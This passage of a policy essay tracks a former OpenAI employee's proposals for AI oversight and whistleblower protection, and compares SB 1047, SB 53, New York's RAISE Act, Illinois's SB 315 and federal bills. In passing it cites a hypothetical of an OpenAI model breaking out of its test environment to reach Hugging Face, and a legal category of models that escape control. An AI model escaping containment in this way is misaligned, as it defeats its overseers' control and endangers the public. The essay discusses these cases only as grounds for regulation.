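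Saunders conceded that he had not defined this part well and had perhaps been too idealistic. He still thought people should at least try to answer to a wider group, even if cautiously. The objection is much weaker against what he asked of the Senate. A body of experts that audits companies and reports to the public is close to what the essay recommends, and it would not require a referendum on each new model.

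### SB 1047 and the Frontier Model Division

California was already considering a bill with many of these features. SB 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost at least $100 million in computing power to train. An early version analysed by the State Assembly would have required developers to assess a model's risks before using or releasing it, with third-party auditors checking their work. A new Frontier Model Division within the state government would have overseen the process.

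Saunders thought the bill could be improved but called it "the best attempt I've seen" to check the companies' power. He most valued the companies' duty to give information about risks and safety measures, and the protection for employees who report a critical danger even if nobody has broken a law. He told Marcus that employees could at least speak freely to the state attorney general, who could act on what they said. Companies would still decide whether to take a risk, but outsiders would know about it, and the government could step in if a decision was clearly unreasonable.

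Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, objected to the early version. In a letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024) argued that nobody yet knew the best way to make advanced AI safe, so the state might well enforce the wrong rules. Its own safety policy was less than a year old, and applying it to a product launch had exposed many ambiguities. It wanted the state to make companies publish a safety plan and be honest about it, but to let them decide what the plan contained. A company whose poor plan contributed to a catastrophe would share liability. Anthropic also asked legislators to remove the Division because it considered the Division's mandate too vague and thought its staff might follow a political agenda.

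Saunders thought the Division could have become the kind of body he wanted, with experts who would represent the public in risky decisions. He said it could only have advised the attorney general, not imposed fines, and that Anthropic could have asked for lower fines if it feared misguided enforcement. He particularly disliked Anthropic's remark that companies sceptical of catastrophic risk could choose not to guard against it "at their own peril", because everyone would be in peril. He expected the first AI catastrophe to come from a company that had miscalculated the risk or didn't believe in it.

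Anthropic was right that rules written too early can go wrong, and its own difficulties are good evidence of that. But the threat of liability works best on a company that already takes the danger seriously. It does little to correct an honest mistake, and no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people. Removing the Division also made it harder for the state to gain the experience that Anthropic said it lacked.

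Legislators removed it, and Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* notes that they put a Board of Frontier Models in its place. They kept the audits but did not require developers to follow the auditors' recommendations. They also rejected Anthropic's request to protect only employees who report false statements or breaches of a company's safety plan. That limit would have excluded anyone objecting to a dangerous release that the plan allowed. In a second letter, on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) concluded that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Saunders took this as a sign of some good faith.

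### The dispute with OpenAI

OpenAI opposed the bill outright. In a letter of the same day, OpenAI (2024) argued that biological, chemical and nuclear risks are matters of national security, which federal agencies have the expertise to handle. It said states would weaken those agencies if they tried to hire the same few experts. The company also preferred one set of federal rules to differing state laws, and warned that engineers and entrepreneurs might leave California.

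Wiener responded that OpenAI had not criticised "a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, since OpenAI mentioned the safety plans and the new board but objected to the state being in charge of them and did not criticise their contents.

In a letter written the next day, Saunders and Kokotajlo argued that the federal efforts OpenAI mentioned would neither protect whistleblowers nor stop a company from releasing a product that would foreseeably cause a catastrophe. They added that OpenAI had already promised most of what the bill required, in voluntary commitments to the White House and at a summit in Seoul. They did not believe that developers would leave California, since the bill covered anyone doing business in the state, wherever they were based.

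OpenAI's point about scarce experts deserves more attention than it received. But it is an argument for a federal law, and Congress was not about to pass one. Saunders suggested in his essay that OpenAI could have asked for a clause ending the California law once a similar federal law existed. This would have addressed the objection to a patchwork of state laws without leaving companies unregulated in the meantime.

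The two men also praised the bill for protecting only disclosures to government officials and for letting companies redact sensitive information. In the open letter that June, they had wanted employees to be free to go public if other processes failed. They were evidently willing to accept narrower protection in return for an enforceable law.

### The veto

The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, 12 days after Saunders testified in Washington. The final version would have required developers to send their safety plans to the attorney general and be able to shut down the models they controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

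Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how the bill selected models. It covered only the largest and most expensive models, so it could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialised ones turned out to be just as dangerous. It also ignored whether a system was making critical decisions or handling sensitive data, so it would apply strict standards even to a large model's most basic functions. Newsom opposed leaving the matter to the federal government or waiting for a catastrophe, but he wanted rules based more firmly on evidence about what AI systems can do.

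Saunders's Senate proposal partly answers this objection, because its strictest requirements would depend on what a model can do, not on what it cost. But the government can't test every model, so it still needs a way to choose which to test first. Cost is a crude guide, though a sensible one if the most capable models are also the most expensive. It would miss the small, specialised models that worried Newsom, but the law could let officials add a model to the list of models to test when they had evidence that it was dangerous. California passed a different frontier AI law, SB 53, the following year.

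### The brief in Musk v. OpenAI

Saunders also tried to preserve a check inside OpenAI. A non-profit controlled the company, and in principle its board could overrule the chief executive. In April 2025, when OpenAI was planning to restructure, 12 former employees, including William R. Saunders, asked to submit a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*). They argued that removing the non-profit's controlling role would "fundamentally violate its mission" (Bloomberg Law, 2025, *Ex-OpenAI Staff Oppose Startup Overhaul in Musk Legal Fight*). OpenAI replied that the non-profit would remain. The judge declined to accept the brief, saying that it made factual claims and did not help her decide the legal questions.

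This was an odd check for Saunders to defend, given how little he had come to trust the board, but he may have thought a weak check was better than none. The attorneys general of California and Delaware eventually allowed the restructuring in return for 20 concessions. The campaign Not For Private Gain (2026) considers the most important to be the directors' duty to consider only OpenAI's mission in decisions about safety and security. The OpenAI Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, to its board, partly to strengthen the Safety and Security Committee's work. His expertise may well improve the committee's decisions, but he is a director of the organisation he oversees, and Saunders had asked for people outside it to have a say.

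## How later federal and state bills compare with his proposals

Since Saunders testified in September 2024, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, and six senators have introduced a federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers. The state laws apply to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of the duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

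Saunders's testimony suggests a test for all four. He said OpenAI often set a release date before deciding how much safety work to do. Suppose an engineer sees her company promise customers a release date before it has finished testing the model for dangerous abilities. The company has broken no law, but she wants to warn someone with the power to act without losing her job.

| | Federal bill (S. 1792) | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
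|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Not passed | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Who may report a lawful danger | Current and former employees and contractors | Employees responsible for the risk of serious AI incidents | No rule of its own | Same as California |
| How grave the danger must be | "Substantial and specific" | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | No rule of its own | Same as California |
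| Officials who may hear it | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress | State attorney general, federal authorities | No rule of its own | As California, plus the state emergency agency |
| Required outside check | None | None | None | Yearly audit from 2028 |

In New York and Illinois, older whistleblower laws that apply to every industry fill some of the gaps.

### The federal whistleblower bill

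The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) comes closest to the legal protection Saunders requested. Senator Grassley introduced it in the U.S. Senate on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It would forbid employers from punishing people for reporting an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation".

A security vulnerability is any lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise obtain state-of-the-art AI technology. The employee doesn't have to show that the theft would be dangerous or that the company broke a rule. Saunders described almost exactly this kind of lapse when he testified that he or hundreds of other engineers could have stolen GPT-4.

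The bill defines an AI violation as either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The engineer would have to rely on the second part, so her case depends on what she knows. If early tests suggested that the model could help someone make a pathogen, she can argue that releasing it before the tests are finished is not an appropriate response. She needs only a reasonable belief, so the bill would still protect her if later tests cleared the model. But if she knows only that the release is scheduled before the tests finish, she can show only that the company doesn't know whether its model is dangerous. A court could easily treat that as a complaint about management.

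Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, supports the bill but wants it to cover reports that a company has ignored its own safety procedures. She gives the example of OpenAI's rushed testing of GPT-4 Omni. This change would greatly help the engineer, who would need only the written procedure and the release schedule to support her report, but it might tempt companies to write vaguer procedures.

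The engineer could report to her supervisor, to a colleague with authority to investigate, to a regulator or law enforcement agency, or to any member of Congress. Including Congress is useful because OpenAI's old exit release made an exception only for agencies. The bill would not protect her if she went to a journalist or to an outside research group such as METR. It also names no office with expertise in AI, so she still wouldn't know which part of government understands the issue, a problem Saunders described to Senator Blumenthal.

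If the company fired her, she would first complain to the Secretary of Labor. If the Secretary had not reached a final decision within 180 days, and she had not caused the delay in bad faith, she could sue in federal court and have a jury trial. If she won, she would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. The bill does not mention equity, so she would probably have to claim lost equity as damages or ask for it under a clause allowing "any other appropriate remedy".

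No contract could waive these rights or force her into arbitration first. OpenAI could not have removed them by asking departing employees to give up whistleblower claims in its exit release. But the bill does not forbid non-disparagement agreements as such, so a company could still pay a former employee not to criticise it in public. The bill also does not offer rewards like those the SEC pays. Luskin explains that Congress usually creates rewards when it passes general rules for an industry, which it has not done for AI.

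Supporters can cite a recent case. Sayidali and colleagues argue that it's unclear whether current law would have protected a hypothetical employee who foresaw that an OpenAI model could break out of its test environment and reach Hugging Face, and who told a government body.

As of mid-2026, the bill had seen no action since its referral to the Senate's health and labour committee, where only one of 23 members had co-sponsored it, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Sayidali and colleagues call the amendment's inclusion of contractors an improvement, though Grassley's original text already covers independent contractors. Congress was still debating the defence bill on 3 December, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers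 Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (December 2026), so the amendment was not yet law.

### California's SB 53

California's law, which the governor signed in September 2025, protects only a "covered employee" who reports danger. FindLaw's copy of the statute defines this as someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". In *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the legal research group LawAI says most staff whose work relates to safety are probably covered, but that courts may have to decide. An engineer who runs the unfinished tests would almost certainly qualify, but one who is preparing the launch and learns about the tests from a colleague might not. Contractors, whom companies often hire to test models, do not qualify.

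LawAI notes, in favour of limiting protection to employees responsible for these risks, that they are often the best placed to judge them, so their reports should be better informed. But a launch engineer may be the first to learn that the launch date has become fixed. Officials could give more weight to the expert's report without letting the company fire the engineer for reporting.

The engineer must also have reasonable cause to believe there is a specific danger of a catastrophe. The harm must come from a single incident in which a model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escapes control, or carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. If the unfinished tests measure how well the model helps human hackers, the law would not protect her report of the danger, however much damage the hackers could do.

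She has a better chance if her company made a relevant promise. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If that framework says the company will finish its tests before release, releasing the model before then breaks state law, and California's general whistleblower statute protects any employee who reports it to the government. This gives Californians much of what Luskin wants from Congress. But announcing a date does not break the promise, so there may be nothing unlawful to report until the company releases the model, when a warning is much less useful. The company can also change its framework first, as long as it publishes its reasons.

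Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for covered employees. According to FindLaw, they must send the person who made a report monthly updates and share reports and responses with their officers and directors every quarter, leaving out anyone the report accuses. Saunders wanted reports to go to every director and to outside bodies at the same time. LawAI warns that companies could probably work out who made a report, especially if only a small group may use the channel, and that nothing explicitly forbids them from trying. The law accepts internal reports made in good faith but protects only those based on reasonable cause. An employee who reported an honest but poorly supported concern could therefore be identified and fired, and have no claim under SB 53.

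The remedies for retaliation are stronger than the reporting channel. An employee need only show that her report probably contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. A court can order temporary relief, considering whether her treatment would frighten her colleagues, and the company can't suspend the order by appealing. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which LawAI considers far too small to deter such large companies, though a lawsuit could cost them more.

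LawAI finds that the state attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when an engineer reports a danger that breaks no law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. Saunders had asked for reports to go to an official with both expertise and some ability to act, but SB 53 doesn't guarantee either.

### New York's RAISE Act

The original version of New York's RAISE Act would have required outside audits and protected whistleblowers, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Legislators first removed the whistleblower section in an amendment. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes how Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing the bill with California's wording almost verbatim, and how legislators negotiated some stronger terms back in. The final text, the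 New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), does not protect whistleblowers or require audits.

Even so, an engineer in New York may be better protected than one in California. The RAISE Act leaves intact rights under other laws, including section 740 of the state's Labor Law. New York State's *NY Whistleblower Law* (2025) shows that section 740 protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", whether or not it is illegal. The section has no 50-death threshold, and it covers former employees and independent contractors. The engineer would still need evidence of a danger, not just of a hurried schedule, and she would normally have to make a good-faith effort to tell her employer before going to a public body.

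The RAISE Act creates a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services. Developers must report serious incidents to it within 72 hours and regularly send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The office can write rules and require further disclosures, and large developers must register with it and pay its costs. It resembles the body that Saunders supported in Blumenthal and Hawley's framework, but it does not issue licences and has no power under the act to test a model or block a release. Developers must also name a "point of contact" to answer officials' questions, but this is a company representative, whereas Saunders had wanted an official who would answer questions from employees.

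### Illinois's SB 315 and the first required audits

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. Its whistleblower section follows California's almost word for word but leaves out the rules on burden of proof and temporary relief. The act does not list retaliation among the offences that carry a fine, and it creates no right to sue over violations.

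The engineer would therefore do better to rely on Illinois's general Whistleblower Act, which was not written for AI. It protects an employee who tells a government agency, in good faith, about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. She does not have to work on safety, believe that a catastrophe is possible, or tell her employer first. On this point, Illinois law is more generous to her than California's or New York's.

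SB 315's new element is its audit requirement. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has followed its safety framework and made the required disclosures. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, but may require the auditor to read them on site and may restrict note-taking. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. It risks a fine of up to $1 million for skipping the audit, and up to $3 million for a later violation.

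An auditor who found that a company had broken a promise to finish its tests before release would have to report any material deviation. But if the framework allowed the company to set the release date before testing was finished, the auditor would have no deviation to report. Even a report of serious failures could appear months after the release. The audit checks whether a company kept its commitments, but Saunders also wanted outsiders to test whether its models were dangerous, which none of the three state laws requires. Large developers have to explain how they use outside evaluators and summarise how far those evaluators were involved. A company could probably meet that requirement by disclosing that it had used very few.

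Pritzker argued that states had to act because Congress and the president had been "unwilling" to, the Daily Herald reported. The bill's sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, wanted safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", as quoted in the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. OpenAI and Anthropic approved of the bill, according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*. Their approval is less surprising given that a company still writes its own safety plan, much as Anthropic had wanted in 2024. The law also lets companies follow a federal law instead, if it is at least substantially equivalent and requires independent audits. Saunders had suggested a similar way to answer OpenAI's objection to differing state laws.

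### Federal proposals for testing and oversight

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers of advanced AI systems to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying them, or pay at least $1 million a day. Saunders had asked the two senators' subcommittee to require similar testing before release.

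A year later, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating another bill but had not published a text. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes the bill based on Reuters reporting. According to Reuters's sources, developers would have a legal duty to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, and the government could block models it judged unsafe. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to test their models, but the negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests.

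That duty could help the engineer more than another whistleblower clause would. If releasing an untested model breached the duty, she would be reporting a violation of federal law and not only a risk. Helen Toner had pointed out this link between safety rules and whistleblowing at the 2024 hearing.

Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October 2026. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026), the draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and it would not require evaluators to have a licence. Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress.

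The two drafts differ most when a model's tests are unfinished. The senators' plan would let officials block the model, and the company would have to go to court to get it released. Anthropic's would require officials to go to court to stop it, and without test results they would struggle to prove an imminent danger. Requiring that proof protects companies from officials who act on a hunch, but it also gives a company less reason to finish tests that might produce evidence against it. Saunders's principles would put the burden of proof on the company.

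Both drafts would override state laws, at least in part. Anthropic said its wording on this was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. House Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed overriding state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group objected that their plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes the narrower FRONTIER Act, which followed in July with audits and transparency reports.

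The best argument for a federal override of state laws is still OpenAI's argument against SB 1047, that companies need a single set of rules. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined other organisations in a letter urging the Senate to set minimum standards and let states go further. Their minimum demands included compulsory independent audits and safety standards set by the government, while they listed whistleblower protection among other measures that deserved attention. That ranking carries a risk for the engineer, because a broad override could cancel SB 53's protections before Congress had passed any of its own. The general whistleblower laws in New York and Illinois might survive because they don't regulate AI in particular, but that would depend on the override's wording.

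### Did Saunders influence these laws?

The sponsors of S. 1792 gave reasons that sound similar to Saunders's. In *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), an announcement from Senator Chris Coons's office, Coons said tech companies know far more about the dangers of their products than regulators do, and Grassley said too many people in AI feel unable to speak up. The announcement does not mention Saunders, the September 2024 hearing or the Right to Warn letter.

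There is better evidence that the letter influenced the bill than that his testimony did. When 22 groups endorsed the bill, Senator Chuck Grassley's office publicised their support and recalled the AI employees' public complaints of June 2024. *Congress Introduces "Urgently Needed" AI Whistleblower Bill* (Schweller, 2025) quotes Stephen Kohn, who chairs the National Whistleblower Center, one of those groups, praising the people behind the letter as "the heart and soul of accountability". This shows that supporters used the letter to argue for the bill, but not that anyone drafted the bill from it.

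The dates also suggest that the bill did not originate with the hearing. Grassley and Brian Schatz, both sponsors of the bill, had written to OpenAI about its agreements before Saunders testified. But Hawley, who later co-sponsored the bill, questioned witnesses at the hearing, so he knew what Saunders wanted. The bill's definition of a security vulnerability closely fits Saunders's testimony, but fear of foreign theft was common enough in Washington that the drafters could have written it without him.

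The evidence that Saunders influenced state bills is even weaker. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, also wrote SB 53, and Illinois copied much of California's wording. Saunders campaigned for SB 1047, but when he endorsed it, the bill already protected employees who reported dangers, so he may have been following Wiener on that point.
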